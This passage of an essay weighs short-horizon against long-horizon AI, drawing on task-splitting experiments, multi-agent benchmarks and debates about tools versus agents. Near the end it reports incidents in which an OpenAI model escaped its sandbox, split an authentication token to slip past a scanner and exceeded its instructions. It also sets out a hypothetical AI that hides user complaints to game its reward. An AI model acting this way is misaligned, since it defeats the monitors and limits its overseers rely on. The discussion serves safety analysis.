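The longest chain had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. It probably failed because of a single faulty line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. To find the fault, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and the ten minutes each player had were not enough.

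One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took an entire turn to read. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes and listing what to do next. A myopic system would learn to do this only through non-myopic approval, because tidy notes help only later players.

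Ought later tried dividing questions into trees, as in HCH. In one experiment, participants judged arguments by checking individual steps. They caught some false arguments but disagreed so often about which steps were valid that the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

In an early test by the research group EleutherAI, the language model GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems with nested brackets more accurately when it worked through the operations separately. With one level of nesting, it got 66% right this way and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 1.6%. The relative gain was larger on the harder problems, but GPT-3 still got most of them wrong. The main weakness of splitting a problem into steps is that a single wrong step spoils the answer.

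### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a simple program cut each novel into chunks for it to summarise. The program then joined about a dozen of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarise, and so on until there was one summary of the whole book. The model also saw summaries of earlier passages for context.

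People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries it had written. Reinforcement learning trained the model to write the kind they preferred. Each summary was a separate episode, so the model could plan within a summary of a few hundred tokens but received no reward for making a later one better.

The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and some of the human summaries got the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries scored far below the human ones. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries of individual pieces, because errors accumulated at each level.

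Dividing the work made training much cheaper. Otherwise, someone would have had to read an entire book to write or judge each summary, which would have cost more than 50 times as much. A model trained only to summarize the opening chunks and combine those summaries did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree of summaries.

Some of the system's failures seem to result directly from the short horizon. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had just read. If a chapter of a mystery novel contained a minor detail that later solved the crime, a summary could leave it out and still get full marks. The model might have learned which kinds of detail to keep if it had been trained with reward passed back from the final summary, or with non-myopic approval from a rater who knew the whole book.

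Other failures happened because the model could not see enough of the book. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asked for a character's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal, but it was an invitation to dance. A different reward would not have helped much, since the passage alone did not make the meaning clear. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues also worried about themes that build up slowly, such as a growing resentment between two characters. Each sign of it may be too small to include in a chapter summary, so the theme disappears even if every summary is reasonable.

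### How voting keeps errors from accumulating

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the whole task fails if any step is wrong. It will complete 1,000 steps correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If three agents attempt each step independently and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. The chance of this is at most

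3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The group now completes all 1,000 steps about 74% of the time. More attempts per step make much longer tasks possible.

| Attempts per step | Chance of a wrong majority | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | Practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
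| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

Voting on the whole task at the end would not work nearly as well. An agent that attempted all 1,000 steps alone would get them all right about once in 23,000 tries, so there would almost never be a correct answer to vote for. This advantage of short tasks is unrelated to safety.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and failed almost completely with more.

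MAKER treats every move as a separate job:

1. A new call to the model receives the rules, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or not in exactly the right format.
3. It collects more answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning position goes to the next call, and the process repeats.

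The researchers discarded long answers because these usually meant the model had become confused. About 1 in 10 answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,000 shorter ones.

All the agents were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each move needed at least three answers, so the run took more than three million calls. The researchers had estimated beforehand that this model would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary options. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more in total even if they had never made a mistake.

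Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead takes fewer calls than a fixed number of votes. If a model is right with probability p and all its errors produce the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a four-vote lead at each step gives about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. This takes slightly more than four votes per step on average, while a majority vote with a fixed number of votes would need nine per step for about the same reliability.

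The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At the same 1% error rate, a 95% chance of a perfect run takes a lead of four votes for a million steps and six for a billion. The total cost for s steps is therefore proportional to s ln s, which grows only a little faster than the number of steps. The cost rises much faster with the number of steps in each job, because every extra step makes a completely correct answer less likely. Short jobs of several steps are still affordable. By the same formula, using ten-step jobs would cost about 9% more than using one-step jobs at a 1% error rate per step.

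### Who supplied the strategy?

Each prompt to MAKER's agents contained a complete strategy for solving the puzzle: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that does not involve it. An agent can follow this rule without knowing why it works or how many moves remain. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test agents' ability to carry out a plan rather than invent one.

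The result is important for long, routine work but almost irrelevant to whether myopic agents can plan, because all the foresight was in the rule. The puzzle is also unusually easy to hand from one agent to the next, since a short list of numbers contains everything the next agent needs to know about the previous million moves.

In a smaller experiment, agents did choose how to divide the task. Some proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. However, multiplication has well-known decompositions, and the model's training data probably included many explanations of them.

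### When the agents make the same mistake

Voting works only if the agents' errors are reasonably independent. Suppose that one step in a 1,000-step task is misleading, and the model gets it right only 40% of the time. A majority of three attempts gets it right only 35% of the time. With three attempts at each step, the misleading step lowers the chance of completing the whole task from 74% to 26%. Collecting more votes lowers it further, because the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. If the group waits for one answer to lead by three votes, it gets the misleading step right only 23% of the time.

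The model's errors in the Hanoi puzzle were fairly but not completely independent. When the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these cases. One move still took 18 votes before the right answer won, for no obvious reason. If the model had favoured the wrong answer on that move, the run would not have been error-free.

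Shared mistakes are probably more common in ordinary work, where a hundred copies of a model may all misunderstand the same tax rule. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each attempt or using different models. This could help when an odd phrase confuses a model, but less when all the models learned the same false belief.

### One agent or several?

MAKER shows what division can achieve on a task that suits it well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups on six more varied benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group:

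- Independent agents worked separately, and the system simply joined their answers together.
- Decentralised agents discussed the task with one another and tried to agree.
- Centralised groups had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results.
- Hybrid groups had a coordinator, but the other agents could also talk to one another.

One of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was no longer available for the software-repair and command-line benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. The agents had the same tools and prompts, and the researchers tried to give single agents and groups the same total computation.

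| Task | One agent's success rate | Best group's success rate | Relative change, best group | Relative change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
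| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of group, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3%. The results varied widely by task, with a large gain on financial analysis and a large loss on planning.

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these subjects one after another, often superficially.

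The Minecraft tasks required agents to craft objects from materials. A single agent could make a stone wall in three actions: look up the recipe, place the stones and craft the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, although the recipe took a single look-up and every agent could already see the materials. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the group used much of its budget on messages about a task too small to share.

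Groups also spend more time coordinating as they grow. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, centralised groups about 28 and hybrid groups about 44. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their data that six agents would take about 69 turns and ten about 157. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large group would have little left for its own work.

Checking improved groups' performance. Independent groups had the lowest average success rate of any kind of group, at 37%, compared with 46.3% for centralised groups and 46.6% for single agents. The paper also reports that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent groups and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of failure rates. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

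### How far to trust the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. The rule was correct for 94% of the model-benchmark combinations in software repair and command-line work.

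The exact threshold is less certain. It depends on a term in their statistical model that is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities between results from the same benchmark. This is a serious limitation because there are only six benchmarks. The office tasks are also an exception, since a decentralised group did slightly better than single agents even though single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time. A low single-agent success rate does not guarantee that a group will help. Of the three tasks on which single agents scored below 45%, only financial analysis improved greatly.

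Their model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it was much worse at predicting actual success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark. They tested only 20 problems for each combination in software repair and command-line work, so a typical success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and the small differences on those benchmarks could easily be due to chance. The results for financial analysis and Minecraft planning are much more convincing, because all four kinds of group gained on one and lost on the other.

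The paper states that single agents and groups had equal budgets for reasoning. But it also reports that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised groups, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets because their overall success rates were almost the same.

### What a group loses by passing messages

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computation more directly by limiting the number of tokens each system could spend on thinking. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a group write after reading C. Then

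I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message based on a document cannot contain more information about the answer than the document does, and it may leave out something important.

The inequality compares what an ideal reader could learn from each source. A real model may overlook a fact buried in a long document and do better with a short summary. Tran and Kiela therefore predicted that groups would catch up when a single agent could not use its full context well. The argument also covers only information that the single agent already has. In financial analysis, the members of a group could search for different documents and find information that a single agent would not have had time to read.

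Researchers compared single agents with five kinds of group on questions that require several facts, using Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 29% and pairs of debaters 37%, but neither had room for much reasoning. With 500 tokens, the averages were 39% and 38%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or not statistically distinguishable from the best. The Gemini comparisons are less exact because the researchers could not precisely control how much those models thought.

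The benefit of a group may therefore come partly from using more computation. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, a commercial product from 2025, several agents investigate parts of a question at once. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such agents used 15 times more tokens, and Tran and Kiela cite its view that much of the advantage came from the extra computation. Someone who needs a thorough answer quickly may be happy to pay for that. But the system was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show that several agents would beat one that used the same amount of computation.

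The benchmarks Kim and colleagues used had no user who could take part in the task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a preregistered test, examined the same principles with agents that serve users. It concludes that anyone who proposes several agents for such work should have to show that they are better than one.

### Agents that look only a few moves ahead

In most of these groups, the agents did not learn from one another during the task. When agents do, adapting to teammates or opponents also changes how those others will behave later, so an agent that considers only their next few moves may settle into a poor pattern.

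*A far-sighted approach to machine learning* (Zewe, 2022) describes FURTHER, a method that researchers at MIT and elsewhere developed. Each agent estimates how the others are learning from their past actions. It then chooses its own actions to influence the behaviour that all the agents eventually settle into, ignoring temporary gains and losses. Agents using FURTHER won more often than agents using other methods in simulated sumo wrestling and in battles between two teams of 25.

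This is some of the clearest evidence that myopia itself can make agents perform worse in groups, because the agents differed in how far ahead they looked while learning. It is only partly relevant to teams with a shared task, because the games rewarded agents for beating an opponent. The agents that looked further ahead also gained their advantage by steering how others behave in the long run. Developers who choose myopic agents for safety want to remove the incentive to do that, at least when the others are people.

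### Which tasks can be divided?

A task's difficulty does not predict very well whether a group will help. Kim and colleagues scored their benchmarks for complexity from 0 to 1, giving financial analysis 0.41 and Minecraft planning 0.42. The best groups did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis but 39% worse on Minecraft planning. The main difference was that the financial agents could investigate their subjects separately, while in Minecraft each action depended on the one before.

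However, agents can still divide a task whose steps depend on each other, and this is easier when each agent can get everything relevant from a short message. Every move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on all the earlier ones, and MAKER still succeeded. The next agent needed only the current position and the previous move, which fit in a few lines. A relay programmer might need ten pages of notes, and a model summarising the end of a novel might need a detail that had seemed too minor to record.

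It also helps if someone can check a piece before others build on it. A legal Hanoi move is easy to recognise, and agents can vote on moves because two correct answers are identical. Voting by exact match wouldn't work for opening chapters, since two good ones may have nothing in common. The relay's faulty line of code shows how much damage an error can do when nobody checks a piece until much later.

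Finally, someone has to know how to divide the work. The Hanoi agents received a strategy, the book summariser used a fixed program, and the centralised groups relied on a coordinator. For a task like choosing how to store a company's data, most of the difficulty may be in predicting what later pieces of the work will need.

Some evidence suggests that the coordinator does not always have to be very capable. In a smaller test on web searches, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company. Groups with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than groups with a strong coordinator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, groups with a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. But web searches are fairly easy to divide among agents, and even the weak coordinators were general-purpose models.

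None of these experiments compared a coordinator trained myopically with one trained on the final results of long projects. The strongest results so far for groups of short-task agents come from tasks where the long-range plan was simple or already known.

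## Would people using short-horizon AI keep up with long-horizon AI?

The groups of agents that did best on long tasks mostly got their strategy from people. Many short-horizon systems would probably work this way too, with people choosing the aims and the overall plan and AI doing the individual tasks. The AI would then not have to match a long-horizon system by itself, as long as it and the people using it could do so together.

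### Two firms

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. They think the human-led firm could compete successfully, even if the AI chief executive processes information far better than any person.

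They divide work according to whether people can judge it on its own merits as soon as it is finished. People can judge a program, a scientific paper or a bridge design this way. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can check the load it will bear before anyone builds it. People can't judge a company's ten-year strategy this way, because nobody can be confident in it until the company has tried it.

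Barak and Edelman call goals "short-term" if people can judge the result in this way. This category is much broader than myopic training and includes winning a game of chess and picking shares to hold for a week, so an AI that learned from the results of whole games would still count as short-term. Their argument is about how much AI adds to long-range strategy, and we can infer little from it about what a developer loses by training an AI on one step at a time.

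An AI adviser can suggest a decision and explain how it would improve a figure that people understand. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The firm would benefit only if it kept following the strategy, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do this.

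They accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they dispute that systems without such goals would be much less useful in several important fields, which would also have to be true for the powerful AI to dominate.

### How far ahead does extra intelligence help?

Their main reason is that the world is harder to predict further into the future. In weather forecasting, large computer models easily beat simple methods over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb.

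The returns to more accurate measurements can diminish quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches about 1,000 times its original size, which takes ten days. A forecaster who starts with measurements ten times as accurate gains just over three days. To gain ten days, the forecaster would need measurements 1,000 times as accurate.

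AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of pinball. Neither a person nor an AI can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces. An AI could still play better by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. Intelligence can help with control even when it no longer helps with prediction. A firm that can't forecast the economy can keep some cash in reserve and avoid contracts that would limit its options. People can understand and copy such precautions, so they don't obviously give the AI chief executive an advantage, though its speed might.

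Barak and Edelman also look at which jobs attract people with high cognitive scores. Their figures, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests, cover only men.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
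| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

One argument is that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the heads of large companies score lower than doctors, though they earn three times as much.

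This is the weakest part of their case. Chief executives' scores rise steadily with the size of their firms, as one would expect if intelligence mattered for the job. Critics added that leaders also need experience and abilities that the test doesn't measure, and that boards are imperfect at choosing them. Barak answered that if more information-processing ability still made a big difference at human levels, exceptionally clever people would have a clear advantage as leaders, and they don't seem to. But people span a narrow range of ability, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about a system far outside that range.

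The essay also gives a reason to expect long-horizon systems to be hard to train. Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system is rewarded only for finishing. About 60% of ten-step attempts would succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts. The Go and chess program AlphaZero could return to any position and try something else, which a company can't do. Barak and Edelman concluded that powerful systems would learn mainly from short-term objectives such as next-token prediction. They also thought reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and simple settings. That was a fair description in 2022, but reasoning models and coding agents have since made it outdated.

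### Replies to Barak and Edelman

One critic objected that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, accumulate, so a small advantage can grow for a very long time. If two firms start equal and one grows by 12% a year and the other by 8%, the faster one will be about twice as large after 20 years. This can happen without anyone predicting a particular event in year 20. Barak replied that simple rules capture most of what is predictable in the long run, and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. His answer works if the extra four percentage points come from a long series of decisions that people can judge one by one, because the slower, human-led firm has AI help with those too. It fails if the growth depends on investments that look bad for years.

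A reader's comment under Barak and Edelman's essay disputed their claim that engineers and scientists have short-term goals. The reader cited Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, which wasn't obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader also said that a great software engineer may differ from a good one by planning a program's structure for the long term, which involves the same difficulty as choosing how to store a project's data.

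The most serious objection was that short-horizon systems might not stay short-horizon, but Barak and Edelman expected a system trained on short-term objectives to keep pursuing them. The language model GPT-3, for instance, could make its own text very easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over. It would get a few bad scores at first and excellent ones after that, but it doesn't do this because its training never rewarded the total score across the text.

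But developers keep training their systems when something goes wrong. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer according to what users report in the first hour after a release, and the AI learns to hide complaints. When the company finds out a month later, the obvious remedy is to label this behaviour as bad and train on it. The AI may then learn not to tamper with the reports, or to tamper only in ways that nobody discovers within a month. The company has lengthened the optimisation horizon from an hour to a month without deciding to.

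The company could avoid this by reading the code and judging it before anyone runs it. It would then lose anything it could have learned from running the code, just as an overseer does by giving approval early. The critic who described this problem made a loose guess of a 40% chance that it would become significant if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. One response was that businesses would have good reason to fix the problem properly, because tampering would hurt them first. The critic thought that a quick patch would often be enough to protect a firm's profits, so competition would favour patches.

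Even so, this critic agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably be in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay the most dangerous alignment problems. The critic mainly disagreed about how long such an arrangement would last.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had reached a similar view in 2019. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which AI is a very large collection of services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. When people want something that no existing service can do, services that specialise in AI research develop a new one. The collection as a whole then has general ability, without any single system having to pursue a long-term goal.

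A company that wanted a new factory, for example, could ask one service to survey sites, another to draw up designs and a third to check them for faults. Planning could also be a service, in which several systems propose and criticise plans and people choose one. Drexler expected such services to meet most of the demand for AI, because customers usually want particular results and can buy them separately.

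He did not claim that nobody would build long-term agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important. It also argues that anyone who can build safe, capable AI could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents.

Drexler's forecast has been only partly right. General-purpose language models now do many jobs that could have gone to separate narrow systems, but people can still use these models as bounded services. Each call to a model in MAKER's million-step puzzle was a small service of this kind. The harder question is who coordinates the services. In a factory project, for example, someone has to notice that the chosen site won't suit the new design. People who do this work may become the slowest part of the project, while an AI that does it would be close to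 a long-horizon agent.

### Gwern's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the opposite forecast in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a "tool" gives people information to act on and an "agent" acts itself. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools, partly because people don't really want advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions would rather get to the destination without driving.

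Agents are also faster because they don't have to wait for a person. If a job takes nine hours of computing and one hour of a person's time, making the computer nine times faster cuts the total from ten hours to two. Even an infinitely fast computer would save only one more hour, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. Speeding up the job any further means removing the person. Gwern's example is high-frequency share trading, where a firm that kept people in the process would be too slow to compete.

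People may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each team pairs a person with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a hard test for people because it has no hidden information or unpredictable events, but it shows that a human partner who helps at first can make the results worse within a few years.

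Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. With little data, having more options can make a learner do worse, as Jiang and colleagues found with long planning horizons.

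Agents gain an advantage by choosing what to learn from. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and we want to find that temperature to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take hundreds of tests or more. A system that chooses each test can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on, and finish in ten tests. Systems can similarly choose their computations, by working longer on hard questions or looking again at the important part of an image.

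Agents can also learn from the results of their own actions. Gwern imagines training a robot arm on a large collection of random movements. Hardly any would end with the arm gripping an object, so the robot would learn almost nothing about gripping. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve it. Records of human experts also contain few examples of how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them.

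Most of these advantages do not require a long horizon. A myopically trained agent can act without asking permission, since a MONA overseer needs to give approval only during training. Barak and Edelman likewise count self-driving cars and automatic traders as short-term AI. In the temperature search, the best next test is the one that halves the remaining range, so a greedy system finds it easily. The robot can learn to grip in episodes of a few seconds. Gwern's case is strong against oracles and advisers whose every answer has to pass through a person, but much weaker against short-horizon agents that act for themselves.

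YouTube is a better example of a long horizon's commercial value. According to Gwern, it replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by REINFORCE, the algorithm Krueger and colleagues used in their prisoner's dilemma. Such an algorithm can give a recommendation credit for what people watch later. Recommendations change viewers' habits, so a system with a short horizon should do worse at this kind of task. However, people might not want a system to get very good at changing habits.

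Barak later answered that he doesn't expect tools to replace agents. He thinks most of the intelligence will come from training very large models to make predictions from existing data, and that developers can then build agents on top of these models.

### What developers say and do

Even Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, don't recommend it for today's systems. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* said that MONA would probably reduce performance, and called for research on whether developers could make it competitive.

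Meanwhile, developers are training and selling systems that work for longer. The simplest explanation is that users want agents, so building them makes business sense, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rohin Shah said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that reinforcement learning was running over a week at most. He expected models trained this way to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals. A week is much shorter than a company's ten-year plan but much longer than the single steps in MONA's experiments.

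The length of tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update of its measurements, reports that GPT-4, from 2023, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so on tasks that take 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

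These results show that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, which makes a system limited to short ones less attractive. They don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding distant outcomes, because developers also changed model size, training data and the amount of computation a model can use while it works.

### The cost of persistence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the benefits and drawbacks of an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane.

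OpenAI also tried the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but it tried to follow the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop it reaching the outside world, blocked the submission, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and then got out. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

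In another case, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the code ran, so the scanner didn't detect it. The model openly explained that it did this to get around the scanner.

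OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. It had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, and was still adjusting them to interrupt useful work less often.

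Larger interruptions followed. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

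A fair comparison has to include this lost time. Suppose a long-horizon system does 30% more useful work each week than a short-horizon one, but its owner has to withdraw it for 12 weeks a year. In the remaining 40 weeks it does as much as the other system does in 52, so the advantage disappears. A two-week interruption would cancel only a 4% advantage. By this measure, short pauses are unlikely to erase the lead of long-horizon systems if they are much better. Shelving a model is a bigger loss, because customers go without everything it could do that the previous model could not.

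The contest also shows how the benefits can spread. At least six later record submissions cited the method that OpenAI's model found, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, from the rival company Anthropic. Anyone could check that the method worked and then use it. This result and the disproof are both "short-term" in Barak and Edelman's sense, since people could judge them as soon as they were finished. They are good evidence that long autonomous work is valuable, but not that AI is better than people at ten-year strategy.

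### Was the long horizon to blame?

We can't tell whether these incidents compare long and short optimisation horizons, because OpenAI does not say how many steps of later reward counted in the model's training. A model can work for days even if it learned from much shorter episodes. The model that escaped was also more capable than those that had given up at the sandbox, and perhaps they would have escaped too if they had known how.

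Some of the failures have other plausible causes. In the contest, the model had two conflicting sets of instructions. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which could happen to a myopically trained model too. If the model wrote the whole script at once, splitting the token might have been a single step, and MONA would have removed the incentive only if the overseer noticed the trick and disapproved of it. An attentive overseer probably would have, since the model announced what it was doing.

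OpenAI switched to watching whole sequences of actions because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. In myopic training, an overseer who scores actions separately could miss the same pattern. Under MONA, though, the later payoff would at least not reinforce the earlier steps.

The shelved release is limited as evidence in the same way. Nobody has published results for a version of GPT-6.1 Astra that learned from the same tasks with a shorter optimisation horizon. Such a version might have stayed within its limits, overstepped them just as often, or been too weak to sell.

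### Restricting long-term planners by law

A developer that chooses a short horizon may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Governments could change that by restricting long-horizon AI. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, *Science*, 2024) proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning systems designed to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period.

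Their main reason is that testing may not work. A very capable agent might realise it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, and a test realistic enough to fool it could be dangerous. They therefore want governments to control the resources needed to build such agents, such as large amounts of computing power, before the agents exist. OpenAI's experience partly supports the worry about tests, since its existing evaluations missed the behaviour that appeared in use. However, OpenAI then found the problems by watching a limited deployment, which suggests that testing in stages can work at the present level of capability.

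A ban on long-horizon AI would remove the competitive disadvantage of using short-horizon AI only as far as governments could enforce it, and it would not speed up the slower method. Suppose that developing a new battery takes one year with a long-horizon agent and two years with people and short-horizon AI. If every firm has to use the slower method, none of them loses customers by doing so. But the public still waits an extra year for the battery, and a firm in a country without the ban could sell it first.

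The proposal also covers only agents above some level of capability. Below that level, long-horizon systems would stay legal, and short-horizon ones would still have to compete with them. Regulators would have to set the level before they knew exactly which systems were dangerous.

They would also have to decide what counts as long-term planning. A law based on how soon each agent gets its reward would allow both MONA agents and a market like the one Chang and colleagues designed, even if the market had learned long-horizon reward hacks. If the law instead limited how far ahead plans could reach, it could ban MONA agents along with the systems they were meant to replace.
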